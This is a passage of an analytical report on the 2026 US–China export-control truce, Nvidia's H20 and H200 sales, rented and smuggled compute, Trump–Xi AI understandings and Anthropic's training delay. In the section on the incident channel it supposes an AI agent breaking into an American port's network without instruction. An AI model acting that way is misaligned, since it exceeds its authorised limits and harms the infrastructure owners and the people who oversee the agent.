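China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November the American restrictions "deviate from the important consensus" between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither ministry cited a clause that the United States had broken.

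The US government says the rule stops companies from getting around existing restrictions. That fairly describes its purpose, but the government had said for 17 years that those restrictions did not cover renting chips. In practice, Chinese companies lost access they had been free to buy.

Washington and Beijing had already argued twice over whether a US measure was a new control. The Ascend warning of May 2025 interpreted existing rules, and the affiliates rule extended an existing list. Each time, the United States could say it was enforcing existing controls, while China could call the measure new. A promise not to impose new controls will keep producing this dispute unless the two governments agree on what counts as new.

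On 24 November China nevertheless extended its suspension of the minerals ban for two months. In Global Times, Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry institute, presented the extension as a sign of goodwill and flexibility. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped to meet a pledge from the Trump–Xi summit in May.

China may have had several reasons for restraint. Zhou told The Straits Times that different American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was waiting for Washington to decide what it wanted. That reading was generous, because the National Security Council is part of the White House. But Trump had also persuaded Nvidia to bring back Huang, who favours selling advanced chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably already planned the extension and announced it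 a few days early as a message to Trump. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm before the 2027 Communist Party congress.

The extension is evidence that the truce can survive a provocation. In 2025 China answered the affiliates rule within ten days, but it met the remote-access rule with protests and then renewed its own concession. The evidence is limited because the remote-access rule had been in force for only five days at the time of the extension. China said its response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies, which nobody could know until the United States started granting or refusing licences.

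### Restraint in denial as self-limitation

The truce restrains each government's use of export controls against the other. It does not limit AI itself, so either country may build as many chips and data centres as it can, train models of any size and use them for military purposes.

A government that promises not to impose new controls is limiting itself in the ordinary sense, because it gives up something it could do. The promise resembles the launcher freeze in SALT I, which stopped additions and left the existing stock in place. Like that freeze, it can calm the competition it covers, because a government that does not expect a new embargo soon has less need to prepare one of its own.

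The truce covers competition over export controls. American restraint leaves China with more computing power than it would have if the United States kept adding restrictions. Both sides still have at least as much reason to hurry in AI, and China's AI companies may advance faster.

Even as a freeze on controls, the truce has a large gap, because a government can deny goods without issuing a rule by taking a long time over licences. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, 56% reported average review times of more than 180 days, and 33% reported waits of over 300 days. More than half said they had lost business. The survey does not show whether officials delayed licences on purpose, or how many of the sales were to China. Unlike a new rule, which is public from the day it appears, a deliberate delay looks much like the backlog of an overworked office,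 so the other government cannot tell whether it is being denied goods on purpose.

Third countries are another gap in the truce. In January 2026 China imposed export controls on Japan, which processes Chinese rare earths and specialty metals for American defence, car and chip companies. In the first two months, Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43% and rare-earth shipments by 78%, according to CSIS. China kept its truce with the United States while restricting a supplier that American industry depends on. The remote-access rule similarly restricts data centres in Malaysia to limit companies in China.

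### The cost to credibility

CSIS argues that the United States damages its export controls by trading them. Officials had told allies that the controls were necessary for security. If Washington then relaxes them in exchange for minerals or purchases, allies have reason to wonder whether security was ever the purpose. They also risk being left with restrictions of their own, and angry Chinese customers, after the United States has loosened its controls. A Dutch or Japanese government that fears this will be slower to join the next set of controls, and controls work best when all the main suppliers join.

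The same doubts affect buyers. Even a company that poses no military risk has a reason to design American parts out of its products if it thinks Washington might cut it off to gain an advantage in trade talks. Once the United States uses controls for leverage, it also has a weaker case for objecting when China does the same.

CSIS also says that by bargaining with its controls, the United States lost the ability to use them for security, since it had effectively paused all actions affecting China after Busan. The November rule shows that this claim is too strong, because Washington acted on a serious gap while the truce was still running. But Trump's remark about Lutnick, if accurate, supports a milder version, that concern for relations with China delayed a security measure. It is unclear how much harm the delay did, given Nvidia's own ban on sales to Megaspeed.

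Just Security draws a distinction that would partly answer this criticism, between foundational controls, which protect long-term security, and transactional ones, which a government imposes to gain leverage. It recommends that Washington say publicly which controls are not negotiable. The London settlement would look fairly harmless by this test if it had covered only ethane and design software. But China has strong reason to press for the rest once negotiation has begun, and the H20 decision suggested that at least some chip controls were negotiable. A public list would also show Beijing which controls it could bargain away.

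The best argument for the bargain is the truce's record. The Geneva agreement ran into trouble within days and the London settlement lasted three months, but the Busan truce has held for more than a year. During that time, manufacturers have had better access to Chinese minerals than during the 2025 crisis, and neither side has repeated the exchange of embargoes that preceded the truce. CSIS itself considers such exchanges dangerous. It objects to what the United States traded, but it does not show that the United States could have restored rare-earth supplies in 2025 by offering something else.

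Both points can be true because they concern different periods. Trading export controls brought a year of relative calm. Any loss of credibility would appear later, when Washington next asks allies to restrict something, and so far there is little direct evidence of how large it would be.

### Agreed rules for export controls

CSIS proposes that the two governments stop bargaining over particular goods and negotiate "mutually acceptable guardrails" for export controls in general. It suggests four subjects:

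- standards for putting items on a control list
- the listing and delisting of companies
- ways to verify who is using an exported item
- how far one country's rules may reach into others

These closely match the disputes of 2025 and 2026. The dispute over the affiliates rule was about listing companies, and those over the October rare-earth regime and the remote-access rule concerned how far controls reach abroad. An agreement requiring governments to give notice and explain the security reason before adding an item to a control list would also have made the ethane restrictions hard to justify.

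The rules could be useful without capping AI, and they would give the injured side a more exact basis for complaint than a leaders' consensus. But the proposal only lists topics, without suggesting a text. The United States would have to accept limits on a tool it considers vital in the AI competition, and China would have to let outsiders verify where sensitive goods end up, which it has resisted since the computer sales of the 1970s. CSIS expects the talks to be "arduous and frustrating". It also wants Washington to build smaller coalitions that can adopt controls faster, and Beijing might see little point in agreeing to guardrails while Washington does so.

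### What happens as the balance shifts

The truce depends on each side's ability to hurt the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new export control benefits the country that imposes it by 10, and the other country's retaliation harms the first country by 30. The first country loses 20 overall, so it has no reason to impose the control. If it then finds other suppliers and retaliation harms it by only 5, it gains 5. Both governments are trying to reach this second situation. China is funding its own chip-design software, and Western countries are paying for new mines and refineries. Neither side has promised to stop, and a truce is a convenient time for this work.

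The time limits reflect this. The first suspensions lasted a year, but the extensions of November 2026 lasted only two months. Short terms let each government reconsider as its position changes, but they give companies little basis for long-term investment. They also make a return to denial the default. If the two governments do nothing by 10 January 2027, the affiliates rule and the wider rare-earth regime will come back, much as UN sanctions on Iran did when the Security Council failed to agree to continue relief.

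China also has to decide on the minerals ban by 27 January, three weeks before existing data-centre services need American licences, so it probably won't know the full effect of the remote-access rule by then. If it is still unsure, another short extension would do it little harm.

Neither president fully controls the truce's future. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for AI chips sold to China. Nixon's trade agreement with Moscow failed after Congress added conditions, and a new law could similarly take away concessions that Trump has made or promised. Greer expects to finish an investigation into Chinese overcapacity by the end of 2026. It could lead to new tariffs, although people familiar with the plans say total tariffs will stay within the agreed levels. Trump and Xi are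 due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, before the first suspensions expire.

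## Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips: US permission and Chinese refusal

Alongside the truce, the United States twice allowed Nvidia to sell China an AI chip whose sale the US had been blocking, first the H20 in July 2025 and then the more powerful H200 in December 2025. Both times, Chinese companies wanted the chips, but the Chinese government discouraged or limited the purchases. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026.

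### The H20's ban and return

Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. By Nvidia's published figures, it performs 148 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H200, so it is slow at training new models. Its fast memory makes it better suited to inference, which is running a finished model.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and sales stopped. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said he would ask the Commerce Department to explain the reversal. Wccftech reported that he argued the H20 had contributed significantly to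 the rise of Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer allegations that the H20 had security flaws, and officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

### Licences for 879,000 chips

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The government collects its share as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, pay the 25% tariff and then send them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route.

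The January 2026 rule that put the decision into effect requires independent testing of the chips in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also have procedures for screening its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calculated that the rule could give Chinese companies 890,000 H200s, more than double the number of AI chips the analysts expected Chinese manufacturers to make in 2026, TIME reported.

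Washington soon approved almost that many. It licensed the sale of 879,000 chips from December 2025 to May 2026, according to data that a House committee released in November 2026, reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The total includes comparable chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million.

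The Financial Times reported a limit of 100,000 H200s per company, but the committee's figures show approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon lists all three, along with the carmaker BYD, as linked to the Chinese military. Together, the four companies account for 31% of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received so many of the chips sent to China. His complaint is fair as a criticism of the licensing, but the figures count approvals, and most of the approved chips did not reach the mainland.

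### Where the chips went

By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". By August ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese regulators had told companies they could take their chips to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. This was of limited use because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

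Two unnamed people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026).

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October and expected to sell none in the next quarter, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

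At an assumed $25,000 per chip, sales of $2.4 billion would cover 96,000 H200s, less than a sixth of the 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong. Nvidia shipped too few before July to explain the gap. Much of the stock may still belong to Nvidia or its distributors, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated it. Either way, tens of thousands of H200s have probably reached mainland China legally.

Kress did not explain the halt. Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to a full warehouse, and selling to China had become politically dangerous in Washington. Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 decision, had resigned the week before, and the government had issued its rule on remote access the previous day. Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of the call, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

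The halt may not last. The American rule that permits the sales is still in force, and Nvidia has agreed to bring Huang back.

### What 750,000 chips could do

If ten companies each had Alibaba's allowance of 75,000 chips, they would have 750,000 in total. One measure of that computing power is how long the chips would take to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, roughly 50 times what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed in 2022.

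Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If they achieve 40% of their published speed, the run takes

10²⁷ ÷ (750,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 million seconds, or 39 days

At 30% it would take 52 days. Less precise arithmetic, which many developers now use for part of the work, could shorten the run by up to half.

But the chips would belong to competing companies and would not all work on one model. The table applies the same formula to other numbers of H200s.

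| H200s | Where the number comes from | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | Ten buyers pooling 75,000 each | 39 days |
| 200,000 | Upper end of what Beijing was reportedly willing to admit | 146 days |
| 75,000 | Alibaba's American approvals | 390 days |
| 10,000 | Deliveries to ByteDance by August 2026 | 8 years |

Alibaba could train a model of this size in about 13 months using its full allowance, but the model would probably be out of date by then. ByteDance had received too few H200s to sensibly attempt this with them alone, although it has other chips.

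Analysts usually measure a country's compute in H100 equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that preceded the H200. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 and has more memory, so 750,000 H200s count as at least 750,000 H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total supply, including what its companies rent abroad, at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The H200s would have added about 27% to the central estimate.

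The technology writer Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. Combined with ChinaTalk's figure for China, that implies about 19.6 million H100 equivalents in the United States. If all 750,000 H200s had arrived, the American advantage would have fallen to about 5.5 to 1. If five companies received 10,000 each, it fell to 6.9 to 1. These ratios are rough, because Wang may not count rented chips as Chinese.

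### Rented and smuggled compute

China also obtains foreign compute through smuggling and through Chinese companies renting it abroad. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is close to the 750,000 in the example above, and it excludes rented compute.

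Rental is probably larger. In May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%. Before the American rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress forecast that rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%.

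The Russian technology site ServerNews cites a South China Morning Post report that puts rented foreign compute at 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. (ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million is China's total from all sources.) If the rented 2.8 million is the "nearly a third" in the Institute's forecast, China's total would be about 8.5 to 9 million, of which about 600,000 would be smuggled.

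Washington's restriction on rental put at risk more than three times as much compute as 750,000 H200s would have supplied. China's overall supply of compute will probably depend more on enforcement of the remote-access rule than on whether Nvidia resumes H200 shipments.

### Why Beijing kept most of them out

Chinese companies clearly want the chips. At the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, even though hundreds of thousands of H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong.

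China's government has to consider more than the buyer's interests. A company that buys an H200 can use it at once, but much of the possible harm falls on Chinese chipmakers, or on the whole country if Washington later cuts off supplies.

The United States had already shown that it could change its policy on chip sales quickly, by stopping H20 sales in April 2025 and promising in July to allow them again. After another ban, a Chinese company might be unable to replace its Nvidia chips or add to them. Its engineers would also have to adapt programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software, before running them on Huawei's chips. Nvidia's halt in November 2026 gave Beijing another reason for caution, because a company that had planned its data centres around the H200 would have lost its supplier 11 months after Trump's announcement.

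American officials had openly described dependence as the aim of the sales. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese leaders reportedly found the remark insulting.

Beijing also wants to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers. In July 2026, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. This division makes sense if Chinese chips are good enough to run models but still poor at training them. It gives domestic chipmakers a large market in which to improve, while holding back the most advanced Chinese models less than a complete ban would.

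The third worry is security. In 2025 the Chinese regulator asked about possible "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. Nvidia said its chips had none, but members of Congress had proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, which made the suspicion easier to believe. Requiring H200s to go through an American testing laboratory would not reassure a government that already had such fears.

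It is hard to tell which of the three reasons matters most. The security allegations could be sincere or a pretext for protecting Huawei. The rationing fits the commercial motive best, because a government that feared hidden switches would be unlikely to let its leading laboratories train models on 10,000 of the chips.

China's refusal is also selective. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. The cards are weak enough to comply with American export rules. Beijing may see less danger in cards that do not need a special American licence, but it could still block them.

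The H200 decision gave Washington little to bargain with. Reuters describes it as the product of trade negotiations but names nothing specific that China gave in return, and it would be odd for Beijing to concede much for chips it then kept out. The United States accepted the political drawbacks of approving 879,000 chips, while China probably received fewer than 100,000. In the Cold War case of the gear-cutting machines, the American licence was worth little because the Soviets had other suppliers. China has no other supplier of chips as good as the H200, but its government still values them far less than its companies do.

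### Would sales narrow the gap or preserve dependence?

Opponents of the sales argue that chips are China's main weakness and that the United States should not help China overcome it. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely. David Feith said in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. This gap matters more if advanced models depend heavily on scale. Anthropic makes a similar case in *2028* (2026), though it competes with the Chinese laboratories that would get the chips.

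On this view, sales would also make the race more intense, because American companies with a smaller lead would feel more pressure to hurry.

Supporters of the sales expect Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia to keep using its software and to spend less on Chinese alternatives. Huawei would then have less revenue and fewer engineers finding faults in its products. The United States would also keep some leverage, because it could threaten to cut off Chinese customers who still depended on American chips. Huang, whose company would earn revenue from the sales, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sets out a similar argument that leaving cloud rental open to Chinese companies preserves American market share and lets Washington see what those companies are doing.

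If Huawei lacks customers, Nvidia's sales would take orders away from it and slow its growth. If it lacks factories and chipmaking equipment, it will sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and H200s would add to China's total supply of chips. Evidence from 2026 suggests that production is the tighter limit. Nvidia can make many times more than all of China's chipmakers together, and Chinese buyers are paying very high prices for smuggled chips. Over several years, steady access to Nvidia chips could still weaken the case for investing in new Chinese factories.

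Another problem with the leverage argument is that China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if Washington might one day cut off the supply, and that possibility is why Beijing limits the dependence. The argument works only if the Chinese government accepts this dependence, which it did not do in 2026.

Chinese policy provides some evidence for the supporters' basic idea. Beijing evidently thinks large imports would hurt its chip industry, or it would have less reason to ration them. But since Beijing can set the quantity, it can take enough H200s to help its laboratories and stop before they do much harm to Huawei. This suits China better than either a full American embargo or unlimited sales.

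So few H200s reached China in 2026 that the year did not really test either side's prediction. The sales hardly narrowed the gap in compute, and there is no sign that permission to buy slowed China's effort to become self-sufficient. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe American policy as still divided between trading the controls and enforcing them. They think a mixture of the two is most likely.

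### How far chips still limit Chinese models

In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said that money had never been a problem for his company, but that bans on advanced chips were. The chip shortage has continued. Suppliers asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China in six months, which together would provide more compute than ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's total.

Wang puts the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones at only six to nine months, despite the sevenfold American advantage in compute. This is probably partly because Chinese laboratories work hard to get more out of each chip, as Brookings notes. They can also learn from what American companies publish and sell, which takes less compute than discovering it first.

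A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, and the shortage probably affects both more than it affects the quality of the best model. The laboratory may also have to choose between experiments and users, since chips that are answering customers' questions cannot train the next model at the same time.

By a rough calculation, the H200s might have cut the American lead by about 12%, or three to five weeks. This assumes that the chips would have reduced the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 7 to 1 to 5.5 to 1, that the lead in months comes entirely from compute, and that each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. Attributing the whole lead to compute overstates the chips' effect, because talent and research ideas also contribute. However, a single laboratory that received a large share of the chips could have gained more than this average.

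Three to five weeks could matter a great deal to companies racing to release a model, but would give neither government a reason to slow down. American laboratories would have slightly less time before Chinese ones caught up, and Chinese laboratories would still have far less compute than their rivals and no assurance that they could buy more.

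## What Trump and Xi agreed about AI in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. On AI, the meetings produced a dialogue between the two governments, a channel for reporting incidents and, by the American account, an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. None of these limits what AI either country may build.

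### What each meeting produced

In Beijing the two sides discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers rare earths, aircraft and beef but does not mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

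The White House fact sheet on the Washington summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

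The two governments' accounts of their September agreement differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same dialogue and channel but still calls the technology AI.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ in substance. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no military understanding. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against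 the risks of AI and keep it under human control, as he had in September.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation.

| Meeting | Item | American account | Chinese account | Kind of commitment |
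|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agreement to hold talks on AI | Not in the fact sheet | Foreign Ministry statement | Exchange of views |
| September | Regular dialogue | Fact sheet | Xinhua report | Exchange of views |
| September | Channel for incidents | Fact sheet | Xinhua report | Sharing information |
| November | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview | Only a general call for human control | Limit on one's own conduct |
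| November | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's interview | Not in Xinhua's report | Undefined |

Xi probably expressed some agreement with the military principle, since it fits his public statements. But there is no evidence that China accepted Bessent's wording, and China could easily deny a commitment that the US has described only in a television interview.

### What a channel for incidents can do

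A Chinese scholar, summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company breaks into an American port's network without being told to, and officials in Washington see an intrusion from Chinese servers. If Beijing calls to admit the fault and identifies the servers, the Americans can block them and have less reason to retaliate.

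The call helps less if the Americans think Beijing would give the same explanation after a real attack. Technical details that they could check would make the explanation more convincing, but might also reveal secrets about Chinese systems.

Neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to report, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but agreed on what to report only in 1971, during the SALT talks. That agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and to give advance notice of missile launches towards the other's territory.

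A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

If the channel works, it could make a crisis less dangerous by giving each side less reason to strike on the basis of a mistake. It would not change either side's reasons to build more compute and train better models.

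### Human control of military decisions

In the understanding Bessent described, the two countries each limit their own use of AI but remain free to develop it, including for weapons.

The scope of the agreement on military AI is unclear even in Bessent's account. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later said that no major operation should start without human involvement. A drone that chose its own targets after a general had ordered the attack would be allowed under the last version but not the first.

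Human involvement can also mean very little. An officer who has to approve 500 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each. If the officer nearly always accepts the computer's recommendation, the computer in effect makes the decision.

Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments' published accounts included this. The United States gave up little, because its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human in the loop for such decisions.

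The 2026 understanding covers far more military activity and would be harder to keep, but the two governments have put much less on record. A decision to use nuclear weapons is extremely rare and belongs to a country's leader, who would not want to hand it to a machine. Ordinary combat involves thousands of decisions, often urgent ones. If one side's air defences wait 20 seconds for a human and the other side's respond in one second, the first side's commanders will want to remove the delay, especially if they suspect that the enemy has already done so.

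Neither side could easily detect a breach. Satellites cannot show whether a person or a program approved an attack, and a military could switch from human to automated approval with a software update. The understanding therefore depends on each military wanting to keep control of its weapons, and that desire may weaken as AI systems become faster and more reliable.

The presidents also issued a declaration on nuclear risks with Putin in Shenzhen the same day. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), includes nothing on AI and does not repeat the 2024 language on human control, though it was an obvious opportunity to put something in writing.

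### Did either side pay with chips or minerals?

No published account describes an exchange of AI commitments for chips or minerals. According to the American account, the two sides did not discuss chip controls in May. The September fact sheet covers rare earths in a separate passage, where the two countries promise only to keep working on American complaints about shortages. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions that summit left unresolved.

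The timing in November also makes it unlikely that China traded a promise about military AI for better access to chips. Washington restricted remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and complained of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200. Beijing was already keeping out most of the chips it was allowed to buy, so an offer of more would have had little value to it.

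But the same people handle both trade and AI. Bessent, who negotiates the trade truce, worked on the incident channel the weekend before the September summit. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry confirmed its senior trade negotiators had held their first talks on AI with the Americans that week. Diplomats and technology officials had led the 2024 talks, according to an analysis from Fudan University, which expected the switch to trade teams to pull the dialogue towards export controls.

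In September, Xi told Trump that the right approach to AI was for the two countries to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He may have been asking for looser export controls without naming them, since they are the most obvious way the United States guards against China.

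The evidence so far suggests that the same negotiators are handling chips and AI safety as separate subjects, much as Kissinger and Dobrynin did with trade and arms. That arrangement makes it easy to link the two later. It also puts the safety talks at risk, because a quarrel over chips could lead either government to cancel a meeting about AI accidents.

The two sides may have been able to make the AI commitments without trading concessions because the commitments required little of them. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said of the summit's trade agenda that the two sides might want to start with something relatively easy to build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He was contrasting farm goods with AI and chips, but by the same reasoning, a telephone line would be an easier first step within AI than a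 cap on training.

### Anthropic delays a training run

The governments avoided limits on capability, but Anthropic adopted a small one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision.

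The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which can make the later training run more productive, and because its competitors have not stopped.

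The effect on the race with China is also small. Wang estimates that the best American models lead by six to nine months, and two or three days is around 1% of that. Even if every American laboratory lost the full six weeks, the lead would shrink by only about a fifth.

### What a one-sided limit can tell a rival

Stan reported in September that Beijing had called the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown fearmongering, which suggests how it might receive such gestures. The remark came more than two months before Anthropic's announcement, so it was not a response to the delay. It also doesn't mean that Beijing dismisses the risks of AI, since Xi raised them with Trump that same month.

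China has reasons to distrust slowdown proposals from American companies. A general slowdown would tend to preserve the American lead, as the 1964 freeze proposal would have done in missiles. Anthropic has also argued for keeping advanced chips from China, so Chinese officials could see its call for caution as another way to hold their companies back. American officials reinforce this impression. In the same interview in which he praised the military understanding, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

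A leader that slows only itself is in a different position, because it gives up some of its advantage and asks nothing of its rival. Whether this changes the rival's mind depends on who else would have done the same thing. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese officials see a 20% chance that an American laboratory would make real sacrifices for safety. They think a sincere laboratory would announce a six-week delay with a probability of 90%, and an insincere one with a probability of 60%, because the delay costs little and is good publicity. After the announcement, they should raise their estimate to

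(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

Now suppose the laboratory stops for a year and lets outsiders confirm it. If half of sincere laboratories would do this, but only 5% of insincere ones, the estimated probability that the laboratory is sincere rises to about 71%. A limit is stronger evidence of sincerity when adopting it would hurt an insincere company.

Anthropic's delay is weak evidence by this standard. It is short, and the company could have had technical or commercial reasons for it. A foreign government also cannot reliably tell whether a training run has begun inside a private data centre. Even if Chinese officials trusted Anthropic completely, they would learn little about its American competitors or about the US government, which has made no such promise.

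Cold War governments had mixed results with gestures of this kind. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, and treaty talks were already planned when Kennedy made his announcement.

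The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev got a worse response when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda, pointing out that the Soviets had just completed a series of tests, and continued its own. In 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which made it easier to verify that the Soviets weren't testing. The United States still kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

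## Draft treaties that would limit AI development

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests without any assurance that the United States would stop too, and it did not. A treaty avoids this problem by binding both sides at once. Researchers outside government have drafted treaties of this kind for AI, and two of the designs differ in what countries trade. In a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, every party limits its own AI development. In a proposal by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, countries accept safeguards in exchange for access to advanced chips.

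### A ceiling on everyone's training

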